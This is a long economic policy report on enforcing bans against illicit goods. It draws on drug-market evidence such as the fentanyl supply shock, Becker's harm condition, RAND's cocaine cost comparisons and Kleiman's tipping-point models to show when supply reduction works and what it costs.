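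Overdose deaths also fell in Canada, where much of the fentanyl comes from domestic laboratories rather than from Mexico, the main source for the United States. A change in American policing or treatment would not explain a fall in both countries. Producers in Canada and Mexico depend heavily on chemicals from China, so a disruption to that supply could have affected both the American and Canadian markets.

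The evidence that the Chinese government caused the disruption is much weaker. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* quotes the paper's description of the shock as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". China did not formally restrict three more fentanyl precursors until September 2024, more than a year after American deaths began to fall. If Chinese officials started the shortage, they must have done so earlier and less publicly, for example by pressuring chemical sellers.

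Deaths may also have fallen for reasons other than a shortage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the war on drugs, points to safer patterns of drug use, wider access to naloxone (a medicine that reverses overdoses) and greater caution among users. Many of the people at highest risk had also already died, leaving fewer people likely to overdose. These explanations are compatible with a supply shock. The Cato Institute calls the paper excellent and accepts that a temporary shock may have contributed.

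Naloxone and treatment spread gradually, so on their own they do not easily explain such a sudden reversal in deaths, and they don't explain why fentanyl became weaker. But the timing varied within the United States, and deaths in Alaska and Nevada were still rising in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with one national shock causing the whole decline. The evidence that the fentanyl supply weakened is fairly strong, but it is less clear how many of the avoided deaths were due to that, or how long the effect will last.

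### What did the successful cases have in common?

Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers who lose a big shipment "can usually just replace it". In each case where cutting supply worked, traffickers lost something harder to replace than a shipment.

The 1995 operation against methamphetamine targeted an ingredient that came mostly from two companies, and Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the operation's success to that concentration. Advanced AI chips look like a promising target for controls for the same reason, since very few companies can manufacture them. Fentanyl precursors come from many Chinese companies, but a single government has authority over all of them, which may have a similar effect if that government chooses to act.

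Controls on ingredients fail when producers can do without the ingredient or get it elsewhere. Of 37 precursor controls evaluated in studies published between 2003 and 2023, 14 were effective. Some of the other 23 targeted chemicals that producers were not using, and others affected only small producers. When American states restricted sales of cold medicines in the mid-2000s, the number of small methamphetamine laboratories fell by about a third, but use did not detectably change because large Mexican producers supplied most of the market. Mexico banned most pseudoephedrine in 2008, and Mexican producers then switched to a different chemical recipe. Within a few years their methamphetamine was cheaper and purer than before.

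Australia's heroin importers relied on a shared method rather than a scarce ingredient. They hid large loads in ordinary cargo, which few groups had the contacts to do. In the 1980s, smugglers supplying cocaine to the United States preferred to bring it into Florida by sea and air, but the price kept falling after they shifted to the Mexican border. Australia's suppliers had no land border to use instead.

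Removing a dominant group is not enough to cut supply if others know how to do its job. Colombian authorities killed the Medellín cartel's leader, Pablo Escobar, in 1993 and arrested the heads of the rival Cali cartel in 1995. According to Caulkins and Reuter, American cocaine prices changed little over the decade.

The Taliban had no such bottleneck to attack, since hundreds of thousands of households could grow poppy. They relied on force and on control of the countryside. Without comparable control, the United States spent more than $8 billion on counter-narcotics in Afghanistan between the two Taliban bans, yet the area under poppy reached a record in 2017.

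Even the Taliban have not fully stopped poppy growing. According to Euronews' account of the 2025 survey, 95 per cent of farmers in Badakhshan and Balkh said they had stopped growing poppy because of the law. By the following year, Badakhshan was the centre of the country's opium production. Several people died in protests that broke out when the authorities destroyed crops there in May and June 2026.

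## When does enforcing a ban cost more than it saves?

Even a ban that greatly reduces supply, as the Taliban's opium ban did, can leave people worse off overall. Becker and colleagues, who devised the price equation, concluded that when demand is inelastic, enforcement can do more harm than good even against a product that does serious damage.

### How enforcement draws resources into the trade

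Because competition keeps suppliers' average gain near zero, what buyers spend on a good equals what it costs to supply, counting the risk of prison. When enforcement raises the cost of each unit, total spending changes by

ΔR = (1 + ε)Δc

where ΔR is the percentage change in spending, Δc is the percentage change in the cost per unit, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, written here with its minus sign.

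If ε is −0.5, a 10 per cent rise in costs increases spending by about 5 per cent. The trade then uses 5 per cent more resources, including labour, boats and years spent in prison, to deliver about 5 per cent less of the good. If ε is −1.5, the same rise in costs reduces both spending and resources by about 5 per cent.

### How harmful does the good have to be?

In the earlier example of a town where buyers spend $100,000 a week on 1,000 grams, enforcement raised the price from $100 to $110 a gram. The buyers who gave up a gram had valued it at between those two prices, about $105 on average. The table adds this lost value to the change in suppliers' costs. It leaves out the harm the drug does and the cost of policing.

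| | Elastic demand (−1.5) | Inelastic demand (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grams no longer bought | 150 | 50 |
| Value of those grams to buyers | $15,750 | $5,250 |
| Change in suppliers' costs | −$6,500 | +$4,500 |
| Net cost of enforcement | $9,250 | $9,750 |
| Net cost per gram avoided | $62 | $195 |

The net cost is nearly the same in both columns because most of it is the extra $10 that suppliers have to spend on every gram they still sell. But when demand is inelastic, enforcement prevents only a third as much drug use, so it is worthwhile only if each gram does more than $195 of harm, compared with $62 when demand is elastic.

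Becker and colleagues state the general condition in terms of marginal revenue, which is the change in total spending when buyers consume one more unit. Enforcement pays only if

marginal social value < P(1 + 1/ε)

The right side is marginal revenue. Marginal social value, or what one more unit is worth to society, is the unit's value to the buyer (about equal to the price P) minus any harm the buyer ignores. This harm can include harm to the buyer himself, if the government thinks he gives it too little weight.

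At a price of $100 and an elasticity of −0.5, marginal revenue is −$100. In other words, cutting consumption by a gram raises suppliers' total costs by $100. Society also loses the $100 that the gram was worth to its buyer, so the gram has to do more than $200 of harm to justify the cut. Rearranging the condition gives a simpler rule:

harm per unit > P/|ε|

The harm must exceed twice the price when the elasticity is −0.5, and two thirds of the price when it is −1.5. The table's results differ slightly because its price rise is not tiny.

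### How strongly do drug buyers respond to price?

Becker and colleagues used a price elasticity of −0.5 because it was near the middle of the estimates available at the time, but they warned that those estimates varied widely and that people may respond more to price in the long run. Newer evidence suggests a stronger response. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, a systematic review by Jason Payne, Matthew Manning and colleagues, found that a 10 per cent price rise reduces demand by about 9 per cent on average. The response was largest for amphetamine-type drugs, though few studies covered them.

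The average covers large differences between drugs. Gallet (2014), in *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?*, compared 462 estimates and found that demand for marijuana responds less to price than demand for cocaine or heroin. That is surprising if addiction makes people insensitive to price. One possible reason is that a heavy heroin user spends so much of his income on the drug that he can't afford the same amount when the price rises. *The Impact of Various Tax Bases and Rates on Cannabis Consumption* estimated an elasticity of about −0.27 for both legal and illegal cannabis flower among American adults who use cannabis recreationally.

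Elasticity estimates also depend on the method. *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior* examined users of khat, a stimulant leaf, in the Saudi region of Jazan after Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen. They used less, but their average spending nearly doubled, which implies inelastic demand. Their answers about hypothetical further price rises, however, implied an elasticity of −2.38, at which spending falls as prices rise. People may overestimate how much they would cut back. But a survey of users can also miss people who have already quit, and so understate how much demand fell.

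The table applies the spending formula and the harm rule to these values.

| Elasticity | Change in spending if costs rise 10% | Harm needed per $100 of price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (cannabis flower) | +7% | $370 |
| −0.5 (Becker and colleagues) | +5% | $200 |
| −0.9 (average in the review by Payne, Manning and colleagues) | +1% | $111 |
| −2.38 (khat, hypothetical) | −14% | $42 |

If the price elasticity of demand is −0.9, the case against enforcement is much weaker than Becker and colleagues supposed. More enforcement would hardly increase the resources used by the trade, and the harm from a drug would have to exceed its price only slightly for enforcement to be worthwhile.

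### The cost of policing and punishment

Police, courts and prisons add to the harm needed to justify enforcement. Becker and colleagues write the government's cost as

C = C₁E + C₂QE + C₃θQ

where E is enforcement intensity, Q is the quantity sold and θ is the odds of being caught. The first term covers work that costs the same whatever the size of the market, such as gathering intelligence on smuggling routes. The second covers work that grows with the market, such as patrolling more street corners. The third is the cost of punishing the people caught.

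This bill grows faster when demand is inelastic. If the police double their effort per unit and sales barely fall, the second term almost doubles. If sales fall sharply, the government has fewer sellers to watch and punish, so tougher enforcement may even save it money.

The government can reduce the waste by choosing which suppliers to pursue. Suppliers who barely cover their costs set the market price, so raising their costs pushes the price up, while raising the costs of a highly efficient supplier mostly reduces his profit. Becker and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on smaller, younger and weaker suppliers, although police usually prefer to publicise catching major traffickers. This advice is based only on price and consumption. A large organisation that bribes judges or murders rivals may be worth pursuing even if removing it does not affect the price.

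### Enforcement compared with treatment

*Controlling Cocaine* (Rydell and Everingham, 1994), a RAND study, is the best-known attempt to measure these costs. It estimated that the United States spent $13 billion on cocaine control in 1992, 73 per cent of it on domestic enforcement and only 7 per cent on treatment. It then calculated how much extra spending each programme would need to reduce cocaine use by 1 per cent of a year's consumption, counting effects over 15 years. The table converts this spending to a cost per gram, based on total consumption of 300 tonnes a year.

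| Programme | Extra spending for a 1% cut | Cost per gram avoided | Crime and productivity losses avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in source countries | $783 million | $261 | $0.15 |
| Interdiction | $366 million | $122 | $0.32 |
| Domestic enforcement | $246 million | $82 | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | $34 million | $11 | $7.46 |

The domestic enforcement figure follows the risks and prices model. Spending an extra $246 million on enforcement imposes $750 million in costs on suppliers, which is 2 per cent of the $37.6 billion that users spend. The price therefore rises by 2 per cent and, with a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, consumption falls by 1 per cent.

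Treatment reduces cocaine use without changing the drug's price. At $1,740 per treatment, $34 million pays for about 19,500 treatments of people who each use around 120 grams a year. A treatment lasts 0.3 years on average, and 80 per cent of patients stay off drugs during it, which cuts consumption by 0.6 tonnes. About 13 per cent do not return to heavy use afterwards, at least for some time, which cuts consumption by another 2.4 tonnes over the following years.

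These figures also allow a rough test of the harm rule. Users spent about $125 a gram, so at an elasticity of −0.5 extra enforcement was worthwhile only if each gram did at least $250 of harm, or $332 including policing costs. Rydell and Everingham put the annual cost of crime and lost productivity from cocaine at $29 billion, or about $92 a gram. Other harms, such as the suffering of users' families, would have had to add another $240 a gram. At an elasticity of −0.9, the harm needed falls to about $185 a gram, because the cost to suppliers and the policing cost are both lower for each gram avoided. That is still twice the $92 from crime and lost productivity.

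In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, criticised the study, concluding that its findings "do not constitute a persuasive basis for the formation of cocaine control policy". Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000), in *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, rejected most of the criticisms but accepted that two might be valid: that the evidence on treatment was weak, and that price rises might pass down the supply chain differently from how the model assumed. If they pass down as a percentage (multiplicatively) rather than as a fixed dollar amount (additively), interdiction and source-country control would look considerably better.

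The committee also objected that the model ignored what dealers lose in prison besides money, and that users might respond more strongly to price than the model assumed. RAND replied that the price a dealer charges already compensates him for everything he spends and risks. That answer holds only if the risks and prices model is right, including its assumption that dealers judge their risks well.

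Rydell and Everingham argued that treatment would remain cheaper even if it had no effect after patients left. Only the 0.6 tonnes saved during treatment would then count, and the cost of a 1 per cent cut would rise to $170 million, still below the $246 million for domestic enforcement. But an elasticity of −0.9 would reduce the cost of domestic enforcement to about $137 million. *Enforcement or Treatment?* (1996), a journal article on the model, calls the advantage of treatment "very robust". The advantage survives either change alone, but enforcement would be cheaper if both applied.

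Later research gives some support to spending on reducing demand. *What are the monetary returns of investing in programs that reduce demand* reviewed 67 benefit–cost analyses of prevention, law enforcement and treatment programmes aimed at reducing demand for drugs. Benefits exceeded costs in 80 per cent of the results, and the average return was $5.40 per dollar. The results ranged from a loss of $18.20 to a gain of $63.32 per dollar, so the average is a poor guide to the return on any particular programme.

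Evidence from Colombia supports RAND's conclusion that destroying crops is an especially expensive way to reduce drug use. Mejía and Restrepo (2016), in *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking*, modelled Plan Colombia, a large campaign against coca growing and cocaine smuggling that the United States helped to fund. They estimated that removing one more kilogram of cocaine from American retail markets would cost the United States $940,000 if it funded eradication and $175,000 if it funded interdiction in Colombia. That is $940 or $175 a gram, compared with an American street price of about $185 a pure gram in 2009.

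Eradication does so badly partly because growers and traffickers adapt. In both Mejía and Restrepo's model and the data, growers produced more per hectare and some of the trade moved to other countries. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but even if eradication cost half as much as estimated, it would still be far more expensive than interdiction.

These figures count only American spending and American drug use, so they also leave out Colombia's costs and any benefits. Mejía (2016), in *Plan Colombia*, puts Colombia's costs at about 1.1 per cent of its national income a year from 2000 to 2008. The country may have benefited in return, since the estimated value of its drug economy fell from $7.5 billion in 2008 to $4.5 billion in 2013.

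### Would a tax work better?

Becker and colleagues argue that a tax can reduce consumption more than a ban, and at lower cost. In the earlier example, the good cost $10 to supply legally but sold for $100 under a ban. Suppose the government legalises it with a tax of $89 and keeps the same penalties and risk of capture for anyone who sells it untaxed. An untaxed unit still costs $100 to supply, while a taxed one sells for $99, so legal sellers take over the market.

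Buyers pay about the same price as before and consume about the same amount. But $89 of each sale now goes to the government instead of paying for evasion, lost goods and prison time. The police still have to be able to catch untaxed sellers, but few remain. If the government raised the penalties until an untaxed unit cost $150, it could increase the tax to $139 and cut consumption below the level under the ban.

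When demand is inelastic, each price rise under a ban uses up more resources. Under a tax, a price rise lowers total production costs because less is sold, and the extra spending becomes public revenue. If a dollar of revenue is worth exactly a dollar to society and the tax costs nothing to enforce, the best tax equals the harm per unit, whatever the elasticity of demand.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, compares a ban with a tax using an American drug market worth $60 billion a year. If enforcement accounts for $45 billion of suppliers' costs and imposes another $45 billion in costs on everyone else, the total cost is $105 billion. A tax that kept the price the same would reduce suppliers' costs to $15 billion and raise $45 billion. Even if the government wasted all that revenue, society would be $45 billion better off than under the ban.

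The example assumes that drugs cost four times as much as they would if legal and untaxed. At the lower end of Miron's range for cocaine, where the ban doubles the price, the saving would be smaller. The example also assumes that the tax leaves demand unchanged. If legalisation increased demand by 10 per cent and the elasticity were −0.5, the price would have to rise by about 21 per cent, to about $121, to keep consumption the same. Illegal sellers could undercut that price unless the government also increased their risk.

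A tax may be hard to collect. Becker and colleagues cite the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that a ban is sometimes easier to enforce than a tax because possessing the good is itself evidence of a crime. Once some of the trade is legal, an inspector has to prove that the seller did not pay the tax. The government may also be unable to threaten evaders with enough punishment, for example because they are abroad.

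Cigarettes are taxed in Brazil, but many smokers buy illegal ones. *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption* found price elasticities of −0.20 to −0.35 for illegal cigarettes, compared with −0.37 to −0.90 for legal ones. Raising the price of illegal cigarettes through enforcement would therefore reduce smoking less than an equal percentage rise in the legal price, if smokers did not switch to the illegal market.

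A tax also offers little advantage over a ban if no use is acceptable. The government would have to set the tax so high that nobody bought the good legally, which amounts to a ban. It would collect no revenue and would still have to stop illegal supply.

### Suppliers' costs, buyers' choices and the harm condition

The harm condition counts suppliers' costs, including the punishment they suffer, as losses to society. Ignoring dealers' welfare altogether, as some people may prefer, gives the same answer if dealers make no gain on average, because buyers still pay the full price and the money goes to people whose gains do not count. Enforcement looks cheaper only if the government counts dealers' income as a benefit but ignores the suffering it compensates.

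Fines are different because the government receives what the supplier loses. A ban that relied on fines could work almost like a tax, but many illegal suppliers could not pay a large enough fine. The condition can also understate the cost of enforcement, because the price does not fully compensate dealers who underestimate their risk, as the Chicago gang's foot soldiers may have done.

Harm is also not always proportional to the quantity consumed. Rydell and Everingham tied the cost of crime to what users spend, so in their model enforcement can reduce cocaine use but increase the cost of crime if it leads users to spend more. That probably helps explain why domestic enforcement cost 7 times as much as treatment for the same cut in consumption, but 15 times as much for the same cut in crime and lost productivity.

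The ban itself may also reduce demand. Prieger and Kulick (2015), in *Violence in Illicit Markets*, include buyers who obey the law whatever the price and buyers who fear punishment. Suppose a ban doubles the price of a good with an elasticity of −0.5. Spending would normally rise by about 41 per cent. If 30 per cent of buyers stop because they will not break the law, spending stays almost the same and consumption falls by half.

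Prieger and Kulick add a bandwagon effect, in which people are more willing to obey a law when others do. Each buyer who stops buying encourages others to stop, so enforcement against buyers becomes more likely to reduce total spending. These effects make the case for a new ban stronger than the basic condition implies, but they add less to the case for tougher enforcement of an old ban, because most law-abiding buyers already obey it.

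Even a new ban may reduce demand too little to stop spending from rising. Prieger and Kulick applied their model to a possible ban on menthol cigarettes and concluded that enforcement would probably increase prices, revenue and violence. They thought legal electronic cigarettes might weaken or reverse this result by giving smokers an alternative.

### What if one unit could cause a catastrophe?

The harm condition is much easier to meet if a single unit could do enormous damage. Suppose a dangerous pathogen sells for $1 million a sample, and each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a sample, five times the $2 million needed to justify enforcement at an elasticity of −0.5. That leaves up to $8 million to spend on policing for each sale prevented.

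The benefit of a partial reduction depends on the risk from each unit. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming each unit carries a separate risk.

| Units in use | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per unit | Risk of 1 in 100 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10% |

When each unit carries the smaller risk, halving the number of units halves the danger, so ordinary enforcement is useful. With the larger risk, cutting the number from 1,000 to 500 barely reduces the danger, and the government has to eliminate nearly every unit to make a catastrophe unlikely.

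Becker and colleagues similarly find that for some goods with elastic demand, the best policy is either to leave the market alone or to eliminate it. Catastrophic risk can create the same choice even when demand is inelastic, because most of the harm remains until the last few units are gone. A policy that cuts use by 5 per cent may then fail the harm condition, while one that cuts it by 99 per cent passes.

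A partial ban can still delay the first catastrophe if the units come into use gradually. Halving the rate at which people acquire them would roughly double the average wait, which could matter a great deal if a vaccine or some other defence was nearly ready.

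## How does the enforcement needed grow with profit and market size?

To eliminate a trade, rather than just shrink it, a government has to make it unprofitable to supply even one more unit. How hard that is depends on what buyers will pay. If a good costs $1 to supply and nobody will pay more than $2 for it, a small risk of punishment deters suppliers. If somebody will pay $100, suppliers can lose most of their goods and still make a profit.

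### What chance of capture stops supply?

Let w be the most a buyer will pay for a unit. If w is below the price given by the price equation, nobody has a financial reason to supply the good. As before, p is the chance of capture, F is the penalty, and c + A is the legal cost plus avoidance spending. A supplier's expected gain from shipping one unit is

(1 − p)w − pF − (c + A)

which is the same as (w − c − A) − p(w + F). Supply stops paying when this falls to zero, at

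p = (w − c − A)/(w + F)

The numerator is the profit on a unit that gets through. The denominator is the supplier's loss on a captured unit, which is the lost sale plus the penalty. The underlying cost equation comes from Becker and colleagues, but the threshold and the numbers below are original to this report and only illustrative.

Suppose each unit costs $1 to make and hide. The table shows how likely capture must be to stop supply if the penalty is $10 a unit, and how large the penalty must be to stop supply if the authorities catch only one unit in twelve.

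| Most a buyer will pay, w | Chance of capture needed (penalty $10) | Penalty needed (chance 1 in 12) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 8% | $10 |
| $5 | 27% | $43 |
| $20 | 63% | $208 |
| $100 | 90% | $1,088 |

The chance of capture can't exceed 100 per cent, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The penalty has no ceiling and rises by $11 for every extra dollar a buyer will pay.

These figures assume that a supplier who is caught loses the sale. Sometimes the authorities catch him only after he has benefited from the offence, and they can't take the benefit back. The chance of punishment needed to deter him is then (w − c − A)/F, which is 40 per cent when w is $5 and reaches 100 per cent when w is $11. Above $11, even certain punishment does not deter him. Kleiman makes the same point with commuters who park illegally to avoid paying for a private car park. If the car park costs $12 and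 the fine is $10, they will park illegally even if they get a ticket every day.

### What does it cost to catch more?

The cost of raising the chance of capture depends on how the authorities find the good. Suppose smuggled units pass through a series of checks, and each check catches 5 per cent of the units that the earlier ones missed. The first check catches 5 units in 100, the tenth catches about 3, and the fiftieth fewer than one. If E is the effort per unit and k measures how effective it is, this pattern gives

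p = 1 − e^(−kE)

Combining this with the threshold gives the effort needed to stop supply:

E = (1/k) × ln[(w + F)/(c + A + F)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as its input rises. With the same $1 cost and $10 penalty, the results are as follows.

| Most a buyer will pay, w | Chance of capture needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 8% | 2 |
| $5 | 27% | 6 |
| $20 | 63% | 20 |
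| $100 | 90% | 45 |
| $1,000 | 99% | 88 |

When the profit w is small compared with the penalty, the enforcement effort needed grows almost as fast as the profit. When w is large, a good worth ten times as much needs only about 45 more checks. That figure may be optimistic because it assumes that each check works independently of the others. If one scanner misses a false compartment, the next forty will probably miss it too.

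Enforcement is easier if the good comes only from a limited number of sites that inspectors can find. If there are 500 sites and inspecting each one thoroughly costs $1 million a year, the total is $500 million a year, however profitable the good is. Inspectors who catch 99 per cent of illegal units would deter supply until a buyer was willing to pay $1,090 for a unit. The number of sites limits the cost of enforcement only while suppliers cannot build hidden sites, and they have more reason to try when the good is more valuable.

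The opposite problem arises when part of the trade is out of reach, for example in a country that will not cooperate. Suppose the authorities can never catch more than half of all units. With a $10 penalty, they can stop supply only while w is below $12. Beyond that, no amount of enforcement spending will stop supply without a bigger penalty. When w is $100, the penalty has to rise from $10 to $98.

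### Profit also pays for evasion

The calculations so far assume that avoidance spending is fixed, but suppliers spend more on it when they have more to lose. At the threshold, a supplier's expected loss from capture equals the profit on a unit that gets through, which is $1 when w is $2 and $99 when w is $100. A supplier who could halve his chance of capture would pay up to 50 cents a unit to do so in the first case and up to $49.50 in the second.

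Suppose w is $100, the authorities catch 90 per cent of units, and a new hiding method that costs $20 a unit cuts this to 45 per cent. The supplier, who had been breaking even, now expects to gain $29.50 on each unit. The extra spending lowers his profit on each unit that gets through, so the chance of capture needed to stop him falls from 90 to 72 per cent, but the authorities now catch only 45 per cent.

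Higher penalties also encourage this kind of spending. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best, because offenders pay to avoid being caught. Some of the waste is hard to see. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that people also give up productive activities to avoid breaking a law, and that these losses may be large in total.

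### Why not just raise the penalty?

In the simple version of Becker's 1968 formula, a harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being caught. If so, a government could save money by employing very few police and punishing the few offenders they catch extremely harshly.

One obstacle is that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If a unit costs $10,000 to supply instead of $1, and all the other amounts grow in proportion, the $1,088 penalty becomes about $10.9 million. Taking everything from a supplier who has $2 million would equal a penalty of only $200 on the original scale. The chance of capture would then have to rise from 8 to 33 per cent. Prison can add to the punishment, but it is expensive, and short-sighted dealers may ignore the extra years.

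A few severe penalties can also do more harm than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Kleiman compares a thousand parking fines of $1,000 with a hundred thousand fines of $10. Both raise $1 million, but a $1,000 fine almost certainly hurts a driver more than a hundred times as much as a $10 fine. If drivers like to gamble, the large, rare fines may deter less. Extreme penalties are hard to keep in proportion to the offense. A supplier who already faces the maximum for one unit has no reason to stop at one. Juries may also refuse to convict, which lowers the chance of punishment.

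A higher penalty may also lead inspectors to inspect less. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a standard model in which the rate of offending depends on the cost of enforcement, not on the gain from crime or the size of the penalty. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and catching an offender is worth $1,000 to the inspector. Inspections are then worthwhile only if more than one person in ten offends. If the government doubles the penalty, fewer people offend at first. Inspectors then find too few offenders to justify the cost, so they inspect less until the rate of offending returns to one in ten.

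The paper treats this result as a paradox and uses simulations of finite populations to resolve it. A government can also avoid the problem by committing to a fixed rate of inspection, even when offences become rare. That takes discipline, because the inspections will look like a waste of money when there are few offences to find, even if the inspections are the reason there are so few.

### The last buyer is the hardest to deter

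Some buyers will pay more for a good than others, so a trade usually shrinks before it disappears. Imagine 1,000 people who each want one unit: 900 will pay up to $5, 90 will pay up to $20, and ten will pay up to $100. With the checks described above, the first 6 checks price out the 900, and another 14 price out the 90. Pricing out the last ten takes 25 more checks, over half of the 45 needed.

For most goods, a government would sensibly stop long before that. But if a good is so dangerous that the government must eliminate nearly every unit, the threshold depends on the most eager buyer's w and hardly at all on the average buyer's.

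As the trade shrinks, inspectors have fewer smuggled units to deal with at each check, which may save money. The saving is small if they have to search large amounts of legal cargo to find those units.

### How a growing market weakens enforcement

These examples measure enforcement effort per unit, so a bigger market needs more effort in total. When enforcement fails to keep up with a growing market, Kleiman calls it enforcement swamping. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a market grows tenfold while enforcement resources grow fivefold, which halves the risk on each kilogram sold. If the police used to arrest 10 of 100 sellers a year, they now arrest 50 of 1,000. Arrests have risen fivefold, but a seller's chance of arrest has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent.

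Swamping also lowers the price. In the earlier example, a unit cost $40 to supply and hide, the penalty was $200, and the authorities caught one unit in five, so the price was $100. If market growth halves the chance of capture to one in ten, the price falls to about $67. At an elasticity of −0.5, buyers then want about 22 per cent more, which spreads the same police effort over more units and lowers the price again.

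In this example, the process levels off at a price of about $60, with sales 29 per cent higher than the original growth alone would have produced. It could continue without levelling off if buyers responded more strongly to price, or if growth led to more growth in other ways, as when users introduce their friends to a drug.

Economists normally expect suppliers to need a higher price to sell more. Swamping can reverse this, because each sale becomes safer as sales increase. Reuter, in *On the Need for Dynamic Models of Drug Markets*, finds that swamping fits only the early part of the fall in American cocaine prices, because enforcement began to outpace the market after 1985.

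Swamping also helps explain why dealers gather in the same places. Kleiman compares them to fish in a shoal. The police can easily see a corner with twenty dealers, but each dealer there is safer than he would be as the only one in the neighbourhood.

Enforcement also increases as a market grows, because police find offenders more easily in a busy market and public pressure brings them more money and officers. Kleiman concedes both points but argues that a market still swamps enforcement if it grows faster than the costs that enforcement imposes on it. Courts and prisons are often the main limit on enforcement, because they cannot expand as quickly as arrests.

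### Tipping points

Under some conditions, swamping can give a market two stable sizes, one small and one large, with a tipping point between them. A market tends to grow if it is above the tipping point and shrink if it is below. Kleiman gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can pay $6 to park legally or park illegally for free. The fine is $10, and the only traffic warden can write 100 tickets a day.

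If 50 commuters park illegally, every one of them gets a $10 ticket, so paying $6 for legal parking is cheaper. If all 1,000 do it, each has a one in ten chance of a ticket and pays $1 a day on average. At 167 illegal parkers, the average rises to about $6 a day each, the same as parking legally. With more offenders than that, parking illegally is cheaper and others join in, while with fewer, the offenders go back to paying for parking. The same fine and the same warden can therefore lead to almost complete obedience or almost none, depending on how many people park illegally at the start.

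The share of people breaking the rule at the tipping point is

(penalty/gain from breaking the rule) × (tickets per day/number of people)

When everyone is breaking the rule, the warden's office can stop them only by making the average fine exceed the gain from breaking it. The table applies this condition to different parking charges.

| Saved by parking illegally | Illegal parkers at the tipping point | Tickets a day needed to end general disobedience |
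|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 | More than 200 |
| $6 | 167 | More than 600 |
| $9 | 111 | More than 900 |
| $12 | None | No number is enough |

A larger gain from breaking the rule makes obedience easier to upset and harder to restore. A larger population makes obedience harder to restore but no easier to upset. With 2,000 commuters and a $6 charge, the tipping point is still 167 illegal parkers, but ending general disobedience takes more than 1,200 tickets a day.

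The extra tickets need only be temporary. Once most commuters are paying again, one warden is enough to keep them doing so.

A single warden can manage by concentrating on one part of the car park. If each row has 100 spaces, he can ticket every car in the first row until drivers avoid it. He then adds the second row, and he rarely has to write tickets in the first because drivers expect them there. Eventually so few unguarded spaces remain that illegal parking falls below the tipping point. A warning sign may speed this up if drivers believe it, but a failed bluff makes the next warning less credible.

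This strategy treats people who commit the same offence differently. That may be tolerable for parking fines, but Kleiman recognises that many people would object when the penalty is prison.

Police in High Point, North Carolina, used a similar approach to drug dealing. They built cases against established dealers and then used the evidence to persuade them to quit, according to Caulkins and Reuter. A conventional crackdown can reach only a small part of a large market. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that an American metropolitan area of a million people has about 3,300 cocaine sellers, and police consider a few hundred simultaneous arrests a large operation.

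*Modeling the response of illicit drug markets to local enforcement* (1993) analyses a mathematical model of crackdowns and finds that enforcement controls dealing only when its resources exceed a certain level. If the police leave too early and nothing stops the market from returning, the gains can disappear fairly quickly.

### Do tipping points really exist?

The parking example depends on the warden's limit of 100 tickets. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) reaches a different result in a model of tax evasion. In the model, taxpayers copy people who are doing better, and taxes pay for enforcement, so evasion reduces the money available to fight it. This feedback produces a tipping point only if tax revenue pays for something that changes people's incentives, such as fines or education, and the effect is strong enough. A fixed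 enforcement budget never produces one.

The two models reach different results because they rest on different assumptions about enforcement capacity. In the tax model, a given budget produces the same chance of detection for each evader however many there are, so a rise in evasion cannot overwhelm it. Kleiman's warden writes the same number of tickets however many people park illegally, so each driver's risk falls as violations rise. The first assumption suits an automated check that covers every tax return, while the second suits a court that can hear only so many cases. Whether a real market has a tipping point therefore depends partly on which stage of enforcement runs out of capacity.

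In the tax model, larger fines lower the cost of maintaining compliance and of restoring it after a collapse, but above a critical level they also create a tipping point. A budget only just large enough to restore compliance takes a very long time to do so. Quadrupling the amount by which the budget exceeds this minimum roughly halves the time.

Social norms can produce a similar trap. In the model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a government can gradually reduce a fine with little increase in crime until the fine reaches a critical level, at which crime jumps, so the government may get little warning. Raising the fine back to just above that level does not reverse the jump, because restoring compliance takes a higher fine than maintaining it did.

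### Why early enforcement may be cheaper

Caulkins and Reuter report that in almost all models of drug markets, the tipping point is much closer to the small stable size than to the large one. A market may need to reach only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size before it tends to grow the rest of the way. When a drug is rare, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, using it carries more stigma, and even a few police officers can make selling risky. These obstacles weaken long before the market reaches full size. For example, once most potential users know several dealers, another dealer does little to make the drug easier to find.

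If this is right, light enforcement can keep a small market small, but shrinking a large one takes heavy enforcement for a long time. The period when light enforcement is enough may also be short, since a market can pass the tipping point before anyone sees it as a problem.

Arrests may do more damage to a new market because its dealers are harder to replace. An old market can recruit former prisoners, and its buyers and sellers have so many connections that removing one dealer rarely cuts anyone off. Smugglers in a new market have less experience, and their risk of arrest seems particularly high the first few times they try a route or method.

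Supply may also lag behind demand at first. Almost anyone can sell drugs on the street, but a high-level trafficker needs contacts and knowledge that people usually gain by working with an existing trafficker. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months while the capacity of high-level traffickers doubles every year. After two years there are 16 times as many users but only four times the capacity to supply them. Arresting a trafficker then may leave users without drugs, whereas in an established market other traffickers could order more.

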